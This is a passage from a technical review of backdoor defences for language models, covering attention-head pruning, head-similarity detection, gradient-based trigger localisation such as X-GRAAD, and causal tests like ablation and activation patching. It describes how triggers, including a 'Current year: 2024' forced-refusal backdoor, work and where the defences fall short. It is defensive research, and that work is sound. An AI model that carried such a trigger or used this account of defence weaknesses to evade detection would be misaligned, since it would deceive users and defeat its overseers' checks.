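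- Reinforcement learning usually picks low-variance heads but sometimes picks at random.
- Bayesian pruning randomly switches off parts of the network several times and removes the heads whose behaviour varies least.

The table shows attack success rates on SST-2, with four earlier defences for comparison. Maximum-entropy training first makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible to disrupt the backdoor, then fine-tunes the model normally.

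| Method | Sentence structure | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Maximum-entropy training | 49.16% | 29.77% |
| PURE | 34.53% | 29.53% |
| Gradient pruning | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Gradient pruning with sparsification | 33.62% | 31.56% |
| Layer-wise variance pruning | 37.35% | 33.01% |
| Random pruning with an ensemble | 37.54% | 32.31% |
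| Reinforcement learning | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.37% | 29.52% |

Layer-wise variance pruning did about as well as random pruning, which is evidence that low variance is not a sign of a backdoor. Random pruning isn't a perfect control, because combining several models may by itself reduce the attack success rate.

Gradient pruning worked best against sentence-structure triggers and reinforcement learning against style triggers, but they beat a higher learning rate by only 1.64 and 0.11 points, respectively. Even these differences are uncertain, because Chapagain and colleagues probably copied the averages for the four earlier defences from the PURE paper by Zhao and colleagues. The averages are identical, although Chapagain and colleagues describe a test set of 6,730 reviews and Zhao and colleagues used 872. No strategy reached the clean model's rates of 25.47% and 17.80%.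 The study didn't test rare-word triggers, which give a head a single token to attend to.

### Heads that become alike

In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) look for heads that behave alike when a trigger is present. They reason that heads usually pick out different features of a text, but a trigger gives every head the same simple cue. Huang and colleagues' DetectViT uses a similar signal in images.

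For Llama 2, the researchers put each head's attention weights from the generated tokens to the prompt tokens into one vector, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of heads. The table gives the 99th percentile, the value that only 1% of similarities exceed.

| Trigger | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.9149 | 0.9921 |
| Sentence structure | 0.8854 | 0.9717 |
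| Several phrases together | 0.9298 | 0.9954 |

These figures compare the same backdoored models on two kinds of input. To show that the backdoor causes the rise, one would also need to run a clean model on the triggered inputs, because an odd word or sentence structure might make heads more alike in any model.

High similarity can be harmless, so Jin and colleagues combine it with a gradient-based importance score, G. It multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, and so estimates how much the loss depends on the head. The safety score is

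$$S = 1-\left[0.7\times\text{highest similarity to another head}+0.3\times\frac{G}{\text{largest }G}\right]$$

A head is suspicious if S is below 0.3 and safe if it is above 0.7. For example, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and half the importance of the most important head has an S of 0.16, so it is suspicious. This rule treats high importance as suspicious, whereas Chapagain and colleagues remove the heads with low importance. Both rules can select the same head, because a head that does little on clean text may become important once the trigger appears.

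The repair keeps all the heads. It first trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples. The learning rate in fine-tuning is 40 times as high for safe heads as for suspicious ones, to avoid reviving the backdoor.

| Model and task | Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
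| BERT, sentiment | Rare word | 99.67% | 11.23% | 92.65% | 91.09% |
| BERT, sentiment | Sentence structure | 94.16% | 15.66% | 89.33% | 90.03% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Rare word | 88.73% | 25.61% | 86.91% | 85.19% |
| Llama-2-7B, forced refusal | "Current year: 2024" | 96.64% | 11.37% | 90.88% | 88.14% |
| Mistral-7B, forced refusal | "Current year: 2024" | 99.01% | 8.54% | 97.01% | 94.10% |
| Mistral-7B, biased tone | "Current year: 2024" | 95.77% | 25.71% | 96.14% | 92.41% |

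In the same study, the method worked much better than PURE against backdoors triggered by sentence structure. It was less effective when the backdoor changed the tone of a response. GraCeFul, which filters poisoned examples out of the training data, left fewer successful attacks on five of six such tests.

Jin and colleagues also tested each stage alone. For the rare-word trigger in BERT, changing the attention patterns reduced attack success to 18.36% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.39%. Fine-tuning alone reduced attack success to 53.37% and left clean accuracy at 92.39%. Changing attention therefore accounted for most of the reduction in attack success, but Jin and colleagues did not compare this with changing randomly chosen heads. Attack success also fell steadily as they widened the thresholds for suspicious and safe heads, so part of the benefit may come from altering more of the model.

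The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, because the method monitors incoming text and starts a repair only when an input makes the heads unusually similar. It therefore cannot clean a downloaded model before the first triggered input arrives.

### Could an attention sink make heads look alike?

The similarity formula includes every prompt token, and most heads in Llama 2 attend heavily to the first one. Suppose that two heads each give it 0.9 of their attention and give the remaining 0.1 to different words. Their cosine similarity is

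$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2}=0.988$$

The similarity between the heads would be zero without the first token, because that attention sink is all they have in common. With the token included, their similarity is well above the 99th percentile for clean inputs.

The safety score gives little protection against this error. A head with a similarity of 0.99 counts as suspicious if its importance is more than about 2.3% of the largest importance of any head in the model. An idle head could therefore count as suspicious because another head attends to the same sink.

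A sink could explain the difference in similarity between clean and triggered text only if it attracts different amounts of attention on the two. It may attract more when the trigger is present. If the trigger alone determines the response, the rest of the prompt may contain nothing useful to many heads, which would then attend to the sink. This could also explain why similarity rose for the sentence-structure trigger, which has no single token that the heads could all attend to.

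The figures for clean text give reason to doubt this account. Two heads that both give at least 0.8 of their attention to the first token have a similarity of about 0.94 or more. Barbero and colleagues found that 46.0% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 give the first token that much attention. If Llama 2 were similar, about a fifth of all pairs would exceed 0.94 on clean text, but the highest of the three 99th percentiles is 0.9298. Jin and colleagues may have left out the first token without mentioning it, or generated tokens may give it less of their attention.

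Recalculating the similarities without sink tokens would help settle the question, but dropping the beginning-of-sequence token may not be enough. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped that token with the one in 16th position. In Llama-2-7B, the sink score at the first position fell only from 0.9321 to 0.9178, and the beginning-of-sequence token was still a sink in its new position.

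## Can gradients locate the trigger token?

Gradients can often locate a trigger when it is a rare word in a BERT-type classifier. A trigger can look like an attention sink on an attention map because both receive a lot of attention. Gradients help tell them apart by measuring how much the model's output would change if a token's vector changed slightly. They are less reliable when the trigger is a whole sentence, and one gradient-based defence barely worked against triggers based on sentence structure.

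### What a gradient measures

Let ℓ be the logit of the class the model predicts, and let e with subscript k be the embedding of token k. The length of the gradient,

$$g_k=\left\lVert\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k}\right\rVert_2$$

is a measure of how sensitive the output is to that token. One backward pass through the network gives it for every token in the text.

An attention weight describes one step inside one head, while a gradient covers every route from the token to the output, including the value vectors, the MLPs and all later layers. The gradient is also taken at the embedding, before any head has mixed the tokens, whereas a position in a late layer may hold information about other words.

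In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested gradients on models whose decisive tokens they knew. They inserted artificial tokens into some training texts and made the label depend only on those tokens, much as a backdoor attacker would. The trained models scored at least 99.7% on new texts containing the tokens. Models trained without the tokens scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label.

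In BERT, gradient length ranked the right tokens first with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests and 0.87 in the worst. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative components cancel. On LSTMs, an older type of network, gradient length had a precision of only about 0.5 in most tests.

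*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared gradients with attention on backdoored BERT classifiers. Each token's attention score was the attention it received, averaged over all heads in the last layer. Each method selected as many tokens as the trigger contained, and the table shows the share of selected tokens that belonged to the trigger.

| Trigger | Dataset | Gradient | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
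| Rare words | SST-2 (film reviews) | 98.5% | 56.7% |
| Rare words | OLID (offensive posts) | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| Rare words | AG News (news topics) | 94.2% | 35.5% |
| Whole sentence | SST-2 | 73.1% | 59.9% |
| Whole sentence | OLID | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| Whole sentence | AG News | 76.2% | 65.2% |

Gradients were far better at finding rare-word triggers, but attention found more of the sentence trigger on OLID. The comparison is somewhat unfair to attention because it averages attention over all the heads in the layer.

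### An important word is not always a suspicious one

The tokens with the largest gradients can also be words that determine the label of a clean text, such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". When He and colleagues deleted the three tokens with the largest gradients from every SST-2 text, attack success fell from 100% to 36.7%, but clean accuracy fell by 16.6 points. Choosing the tokens by attention instead reduced clean accuracy by only 8.3 points, but 70.7% of attacks still succeeded.

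The attacker had inserted one, three or five trigger words at random into each text. Deleting three tokens leaves at least two triggers in the texts that received five, about a third of the total, which could account for most of the remaining 36.7%.

To protect clean texts, He and colleagues then deleted a token only if its gradient was below a threshold. This seems backwards, but it follows from their use of the loss instead of the logit. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

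$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_k}=-(1-p)\,\frac{\partial (z_{\text{predicted}}-z_{\text{other}})}{\partial e_k}$$

where p is the probability of the predicted class and the z terms are logits. A trigger makes the model very confident, so 1 − p is close to zero and every gradient in the text shrinks. The order of the tokens stays the same, because the factor is the same for all of them. A small gradient can therefore mark a suspicious text, while the ranking within it still points to the trigger.

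With the threshold, clean accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, but 60.4% of attacks succeeded. When He and colleagues gave the method the true number of triggers in each text, the attack success rate fell to 12.2%.

A defence can also work without locating the trigger precisely, so a large fall in attack success is weak evidence that it has found the right token. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that passes the prediction score back through the network to find influential words, then masks them. On average, 16% of the words it identified in the training data were triggers, and it found 65% of all triggers, but it still reduced attack success by 79.97 points.

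### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient measures the effect of very small changes to the input, so it can be zero for a token that strongly affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and a strong trigger could push a model's output into a similar flat region.

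Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

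For text, the baseline might be a vector of zeros or the embedding of a mask token, and the choice can greatly change the result. In one of Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.99 with a mask token as the baseline, 0.59 with zeros and 0.28 with a padding token. Across all nine tests, precision with the mask token ranged from 0.47 to 0.99. Integrated gradients were much worse than simple gradient length at finding the planted tokens, even though they solve saturation in theory.

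It is also hard to divide credit between tokens that work together. Suppose a trigger has two parts and the output is min(x₁, x₂), so that neither part works alone. With a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. Another method, Shapley-Shubik, would give each part half. Sundararajan and colleagues note that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

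Gradients can miss the trigger when an attacker inserts it twice and one copy is enough. If the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) and both copies are present (x₁ = x₂ = 1), both gradients are zero, and deleting either copy alone changes nothing. Integrated gradients give each copy 0.5.

Some backdoors have no trigger token for gradients to locate. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that integrated gradients concentrated on "cf" when that word was the trigger, but not on any particular word when the trigger was the length of the input.

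### Attributing a prediction to attention

*Self-Attention Attribution* applies integrated gradients to the attention weights themselves. If A is the set of attention matrices in one layer, the attribution for head h is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A)=A_h\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The baseline is a layer in which no token attends to anything, and 20 steps are enough to approximate the integral. Along the way, the weights in each row add up to α instead of 1, so the method tests the model on attention patterns that it never produces in normal use.

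Because a head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors f(x), the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Attr}_{ij}=A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\cdot\bar g_i$$

where ḡ is the average gradient of the model's output with respect to the head's output at position i. The value-weighted contribution is the length of A f(x). Attribution also takes account of whether that vector points in a direction that affects the prediction. In an example from the paper, BERT judged that one sentence contradicted another. SEP received large attention weights but little attribution, while the links between "don't" and "I know" received the most.

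Lyu and colleagues used this method in their 2022 study of focus drifting. When they inserted the trigger "entirely" into one review, the highest attribution moved from "brilliant" to the trigger. The table gives average attention and attribution to the trigger in the drifting heads of backdoored models. For comparison, the last column gives the gain per head from their pruning test.

| Dataset | Type of head | Attention | Attribution | Gain per pruned head (points) |
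|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Semantic | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| IMDB | Separator | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| IMDB | Non-semantic | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Amazon | Semantic | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.78 |
| Amazon | Separator | 0.68 | 0.22 | 1.20 |
| Amazon | Non-semantic | 0.49 | 0.15 | 1.36 |

In clean models, attribution to the same words was 0.02 or less. This contrast may be exaggerated, because few clean models had any drifting heads and the rest may have been counted as zeros in the averages.

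Lyu and colleagues concluded that drifting is the most effective way to change a model's output. Attribution to attention weights can't establish that, because it doesn't compare them with the MLPs or other routes. The attribution results also conflict with the pruning results. On Amazon, semantic heads had the highest attribution but the smallest gain per pruned head, while non-semantic heads had the lowest attribution but the largest gain. The pruning test has its own weaknesses, but given this conflict, a defender can't use attribution alone to choose which heads to prune.

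### Combining attention and gradients

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine the two signals in a defence called X-GRAAD. It checks each text as it arrives and does not retrain the model:

1. Average the attention matrices of all heads in all layers. For each token k, add up the attention it receives from every position to get r.
2. Calculate the gradient length g for each token, using the logit of the predicted class.
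3. Give each token the score below.
4. Take the highest token score as the score of the whole text. Flag the text if this reaches a threshold, usually the 95th percentile of scores on clean texts.
5. In a flagged text, insert or replace one or two characters in the most suspicious token or tokens, then run the model again.

$$s_k=(r_k-\bar r)\times\frac{g_k}{\bar g}$$

The bars denote averages over the text. The attention weights from each position add up to 1, so the average attention received is always 1. The example below uses invented numbers for the text "cf the dull film" and a separator.

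| Token | Attention received | Relative gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 1.5 | 3.0 | (1.5 − 1) × 3.0 = 1.50 |
| the | 0.2 | 0.3 | (0.2 − 1) × 0.3 = −0.24 |
| dull | 0.4 | 1.1 | (0.4 − 1) × 1.1 = −0.66 |
| film | 0.3 | 0.4 | (0.3 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.28 |
| separator | 2.6 | 0.2 | (2.6 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.32 |

Attention alone would select the separator. The product ranks "cf" first, because the output is much more sensitive to it.

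Gradients alone would also find "cf" here, but in a clean review they might select "dull". The product makes this less likely because any token with below-average attention has a negative score. This could prevent some of the damage to clean texts that He and colleagues saw, but it would also miss a trigger with below-average attention, however large its gradient.

Das and colleagues compared the combined score with each signal alone on AG News, using three models and two rare-word attacks. The combined score gave the lowest attack success rate in every case. This is good evidence that attention adds useful information to the gradient, at least for rare-word triggers.

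### How well X-GRAAD works

The main tests covered BERT and two smaller related models, DistilBERT and ALBERT. In BERT, attack success fell to zero for all three attacks on all three datasets. The table compares X-GRAAD with PURE and with ONION, which deletes words that make a text less fluent. It includes some of the weaker results and two results from additional tests on RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

| Model, attack and dataset | Attack success with ONION | With PURE | With X-GRAAD | Clean accuracy with X-GRAAD |
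|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, BadNets, SST-2 | 14.2% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| DistilBERT, word substitution, SST-2 | 20.5% | 72.8% | 2.7% | 90.2% |
| ALBERT, word substitution, SST-2 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 20.1% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa, word substitution, AG News | 3.6% | 91.0% | 26.9% | 95.5% |
| DeBERTa, BadNets, AG News | 3.9% | – | 48.5% | 94.1% |

The zeros are surprising because a model with 92.3% clean accuracy should still misclassify some reviews into the attacker's target class after the trigger is gone. Das and colleagues may have excluded these mistakes from the count, or corrupting a token may push predictions away from the target class.

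For ALBERT, they lowered the threshold to the 65th percentile, which by design flags about 35% of clean texts. They say ALBERT's scores are lower and less spread out because it reuses one attention block in every layer. But a percentile already adjusts for lower scores, so the change suggests that clean and triggered texts overlap more in this model. They also describe the 65th percentile as close to one standard deviation above the mean, but in a normal distribution, one standard deviation above the mean is the 84th percentile, which would flag only 16% of clean texts.

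Most of the triggers were short, rare words. Das and colleagues also tried three phrases on BERT, and X-GRAAD reduced attack success to between 1.2% and 5.8%. In their examples, one word, such as "crimson" in "a crimson echo", dominated the scores, so corrupting that word could disable the whole phrase. "The silver quill" was a weak test, because ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced its success to 4.0%.

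They did not test triggers made of sentence structure, but *IMBERT* did, and its gradient method reduced the attack's success on SST-2 only from 95.5% to 94.1%. He et al. blame poor paraphrases that change the meaning of the text. That can explain only a small part of the failure, since a clean model still classified 82.2% of the paraphrased texts correctly.

X-GRAAD also needs clean texts to set its threshold, and access to the model's attention weights and gradients. A customer who can only send text to a model and read its answers couldn't use this method.

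### Why a high score does not prove a cause

A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change to an embedding, but text can change only by whole tokens. Finding out what a token does requires changing it and running the model again. X-GRAAD does this in its last step, and if the label changes back, the token probably mattered. However, corrupting an ordinary word like "dull" in a clean review might change the label too. Das and colleagues report no control that corrupts a random token in the same texts.

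Even a successful correction would not show which head carried the trigger's influence. X-GRAAD multiplies the total attention a token receives by the output's total sensitivity to that token, and the two totals may come from different parts of the network. Some heads could attend strongly to "cf" without affecting the label, while the trigger affects the label through another head that attends to it much less.

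In some tests in *LLM Forensics*, ablating features that detected a trigger well did little to reduce its effect. In one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model, two types of sparse autoencoder had features that identified the French trigger perfectly. Ablating the selected features of one type cut the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points, but ablating those of the other cut it by only 6. These are the best results for each type and may come from different training runs.

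## How is a head shown to cause a behaviour?

Researchers show that a head causes a behaviour by changing the head's output and checking whether the behaviour changes. The most informative version of this test replaces the output with one the same head produced on a closely matched prompt. The result can still mislead because other heads may compensate for the change, and with hundreds of heads to test, some will look important by chance.

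### Ablation

Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative. The text, the weights and all earlier computation stay the same, while later layers run on the altered residual stream. The test therefore measures the head's total effect, including its effect through later heads and MLPs. A large effect can mean different things depending on what replaces the output.

| Replacement for the head's output | What a large effect shows |
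|---|---|
| Zeros | The model needs something in the output, possibly only a constant |
| The head's average output over many texts | The model needs information that varies between texts |
| The head's output on an unrelated text | The model needs information about this particular text |
| The output the head would give if it attended evenly to all visible tokens | The model needs the head's choice of where to attend, or can't handle the output of even attention |

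Replacing a head's output with zeros is the crudest choice. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that there is nothing special about an activation of zero. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with massive activations, setting them to zero nearly halved the model's accuracy, but setting them to their averages changed almost nothing. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that averages also take a model too far from activations it could really produce. Using the head's output from another text avoids that problem, at least for the head itself.

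Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one side effect of ablating a head. A model divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing logits. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that remains. They ablated one head in the small model Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it mattered most. The amplification occurred on 100% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, 98.75% when they used averages, and 90.66% when they used outputs from other texts. Zeroing another head could raise the logit of the correct token even though that head had been supporting the token.

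Zeroing can also exaggerate a signal instead of removing it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure the strength of the signal that remains after a replacement as

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's outputs on two matched prompts, and Δ is its output on the other prompt minus its output on this one. The normal output has a λ of 1, a neutral one has 0, and the other prompt's output has −1. Suppose that a component outputs 6 on a true statement and 4 on a matched false one. Replacing the 6 with zero gives a λ of −5, which is five times as far towards "false" as the false statement itself. Replacing the 4 with zero gives a λ of 5, so the "ablation" makes the original signal five times as strong.

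Even attention has a different drawback. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) sets the weights to

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{i+1}\quad\text{for } j\le i$$

counting positions from zero. This keeps the head's values and output matrix but removes any preference for particular tokens. If the head normally rests on an attention sink, however, even attention switches it on. In the earlier example of a separator with a weight of 0.90 and a content word with 0.10, even attention would raise the content word's contribution from 0.40 to 2. The large effects that *Backdoor Collapse* obtained with uniform patterns could partly reflect this kind of disruption.

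### Patching from a matched prompt

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the one it produced on a second prompt. It can reveal only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations.

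Suppose a language model labels film reviews and the word "cf" makes it answer "positive". The triggered prompt is "cf the film was dull", and the matched prompt is "xk the film was dull", where "xk" is a fake trigger. The fake trigger controls for the presence of an odd word. Deleting "cf" would make a worse comparison because it would shift every position and redistribute attention. Let D be the log-probability of "positive" minus the log-probability of "negative". The table uses invented numbers and assumes the model can give only these two answers.

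| Prompt | Source of the head's output | D | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered | Triggered prompt | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Fake trigger | Fake-trigger prompt | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Fake trigger | Triggered prompt | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| Triggered | Fake-trigger prompt | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The trigger changes D by 5. The third row shows what happens when the head's triggered output goes into the fake-trigger run. The fraction of the effect recovered is

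$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{fake}}}{D_{\text{triggered}}-D_{\text{fake}}}=\frac{-1.0-(-3.0)}{2.0-(-3.0)}=0.4$$

This patch, called denoising, tests whether the head's output is sufficient to produce the behaviour when the rest of the prompt doesn't. The fourth row shows the reverse patch, called noising, which tests whether the head's output is necessary. Removing the head's triggered output reduces the effect by only 0.5 of the 5 points, or 10%. The head can therefore produce a good part of the behaviour, but the model hardly depends on it.

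Such a result is likely when several heads carry the same signal. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate. If either of two heads is enough, denoising them one at a time finds both, but noising them one at a time finds neither. In an AND gate, where the behaviour needs both heads, the results are reversed. The two pieces of Shen and colleagues' trigger "uw" may feed a mechanism like an AND gate, since "u" alone did nothing.

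A head can be sufficient to restore the behaviour without detecting the trigger itself. Because its output depends on the outputs of earlier heads, a late head can restore the behaviour just by passing on their result.

### The measure and the contrast prompt

The same patches look weaker under other measures. The first patch recovers 27% of the effect on the probability of "positive", and the second removes 8%. Attack success rate would show no effect from either patch, because neither changes the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against such all-or-nothing measures when searching for components, though these measures can suit a final check.

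D also has a weakness, because a patch that merely destroyed the model's ability to judge the review would bring D close to zero, which would count as recovering 60% of the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's score separately and comparing several measures. One could also patch in the head's output from an unrelated review without the trigger. If D rose just as much, the patch would be causing damage rather than carrying the trigger's signal.

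Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much these choices matter. They used the small model GPT-2 and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of the name movers when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they instead changed "Mary" and the first "John".

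Probability was a poor measure because it can't fall below zero. In one set of tests, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03 before patching, so no head could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability revealed only one of the two heads known to work against the correct name, while measuring the difference in logits revealed both.

Zhang and Nanda also compared adding random noise to a word's embedding with replacing the word, and the two methods found different heads. On normal sentences, the name movers gave the right name an average of 0.58 of their attention, but with noise they gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. The noise disrupted the mechanism under study as well as removing information. They recommend replacing words with similar ones of the same length.

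### Where a head looks and what it writes

Ablation and ordinary patching replace a head's whole output, so neither shows whether its attention matters. In the transformer studied in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which makes predictions from tables, concentrated attention alone did not make a head necessary. Two heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention, with an entropy of 0.22 on one dataset, but ablating one had a large effect and ablating the other did not.

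To test concentration directly, an analyst can take the attention pattern from one run and the values from another. A head computes the two separately, so the analyst can combine them freely:

$$y_i=\sum_j A_{ij}^{(\text{run 1})}\,f\!\left(x_j^{(\text{run 2})}\right)$$

In the film example, suppose the head affects D only directly and only through the position of "cf" or "xk". It gives "cf" a weight of 0.8 and "xk" a weight of 0.1. The value at "cf" would raise D by 2.6 at full weight, and the value at "xk" by 0.8. The analyst runs the fake-trigger prompt and patches in each combination.

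| Attention pattern from | Values from | Head's contribution to D | Fraction of the trigger's effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake trigger | Fake trigger | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |
| Triggered | Fake trigger | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Fake trigger | Triggered | 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Triggered | Triggered | 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.08 | 0.40 |

Here the head must both attend to the trigger and receive the right vector from it. If the values alone recovered 0.40, the shift in attention would be irrelevant. If the attention pattern alone recovered 0.40, the head would only need to attend to that position, whatever word was there.

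The reverse test shows whether the head's concentration of attention on the trigger is necessary for the behaviour. The analyst runs the triggered prompt and keeps its value vectors, but replaces the head's attention pattern with the one from the fake-trigger run. If the behaviour persists, it doesn't depend on this head's shift of attention to the trigger, even if that shift looks striking on an attention map.

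Many current models use grouped-query attention, which *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes as several heads sharing one set of keys and values. Changing the shared values would alter the whole group, so the swap has to be made inside a single head's weighted sum.

A head may not be where the process starts, even if its concentrated attention is necessary for the behaviour. Zhang and Nanda restored only the values in a group of earlier heads, which fully recovered the model's preference for the right name and returned the name movers' attention nearly to normal. The earlier heads' output had therefore determined where the name movers attended.

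### Following a path, and estimating many patches at once

Path patching can trace that kind of connection because it lets a change to one head reach only one later component, such as a second head, whereas in ordinary patching the change can reach every later component. The analyst records what the first head sends to the second on the matched prompt, then substitutes only that part of the second head's input. If the behaviour changes, the first head influences it through the second. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this can distinguish a head that acts only through a second head from one that acts directly while the second head adjusts its effect. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

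Patching every component separately can be very expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the patches from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial a}$$

Here a is a component's activation, a′ is its replacement, and the gradient comes from the original run. The method doesn't replace any activations, so a high score only predicts that a real patch would have an effect. Kramár and colleagues use these scores to shortlist components, which they then check with real patches.

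The estimate can be badly wrong when attention is concentrated. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the trigger's score is 4 higher than the other token's, which gives the trigger a weight of 0.98. With the fake trigger's key, the score is 4 lower than the other token's and the weight is 0.02. The real change is −0.96, but the gradient gives an estimate of only −0.14 because the softmax is almost flat at the starting point. When an analyst patches queries or keys, attribution patching can therefore overlook a head that switches sharply to the trigger. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

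Later layers can also bend the response. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to them rather than to the patched component. They score the reliability of an estimate as

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

where δ = a′ − a and H describes how the gradient itself changes. A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is sound, while a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. They recommend screening all heads with attribution patching, flagging the unreliable scores and correcting only those. In Llama-3.1-8B, a five-step version of their correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

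### When other heads compensate

A behaviour can survive the loss of the head that normally produces it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model by replacing their output as the model recalled facts. Compensation was strongest when they ablated middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation, the highest share for any layer.

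Rushing and Nanda found that compensation also occurs when a single head is ablated, but it is partial on average and very uneven. On some tokens it more than makes up for the missing head, so the model does better without that head. They attribute perhaps 30% of the compensation to the change in normalisation described above, which occurs even if no other head responds.

In the GPT-2 name task, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three name movers reduces the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate for most of the loss. Removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that compensation also occurs when a larger group is removed, measuring a repair of 0.97 logits after ten heads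 were ablated in the larger GPT-2 XL. Other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51 of those logits.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues remove the known heads, then measure how much more each remaining head matters than before. This method ranked the documented backups above other heads 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that some components always counteract a signal, so when an ablation weakens the signal, they counteract it less, which looks like repair. They varied the strength of a true-or-false signal in four chat models. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably in proportion to it, including 52 that counteracted it. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 name task also behaved this way.

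*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for standing opposition. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers partly reversed each other's output during normal use. But GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so this pattern can't explain the backups found in GPT-2.

A small effect from ablating one head is weak evidence that the head is unimportant, because backup heads may compensate for it. Denoising can detect a head that has backups. Ablating the suspected head and its likely backups together is a further check.

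### Comparing with other heads

Testing many heads creates a risk of false discoveries. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. If the effects in a 144-head model were only normally distributed noise, about six or seven heads would still pass. The heads they detected belonged to a circuit that researchers already knew, but a newly discovered backdoor has no known circuit to check against. One safeguard is to choose heads on one set of prompts and test them on another.

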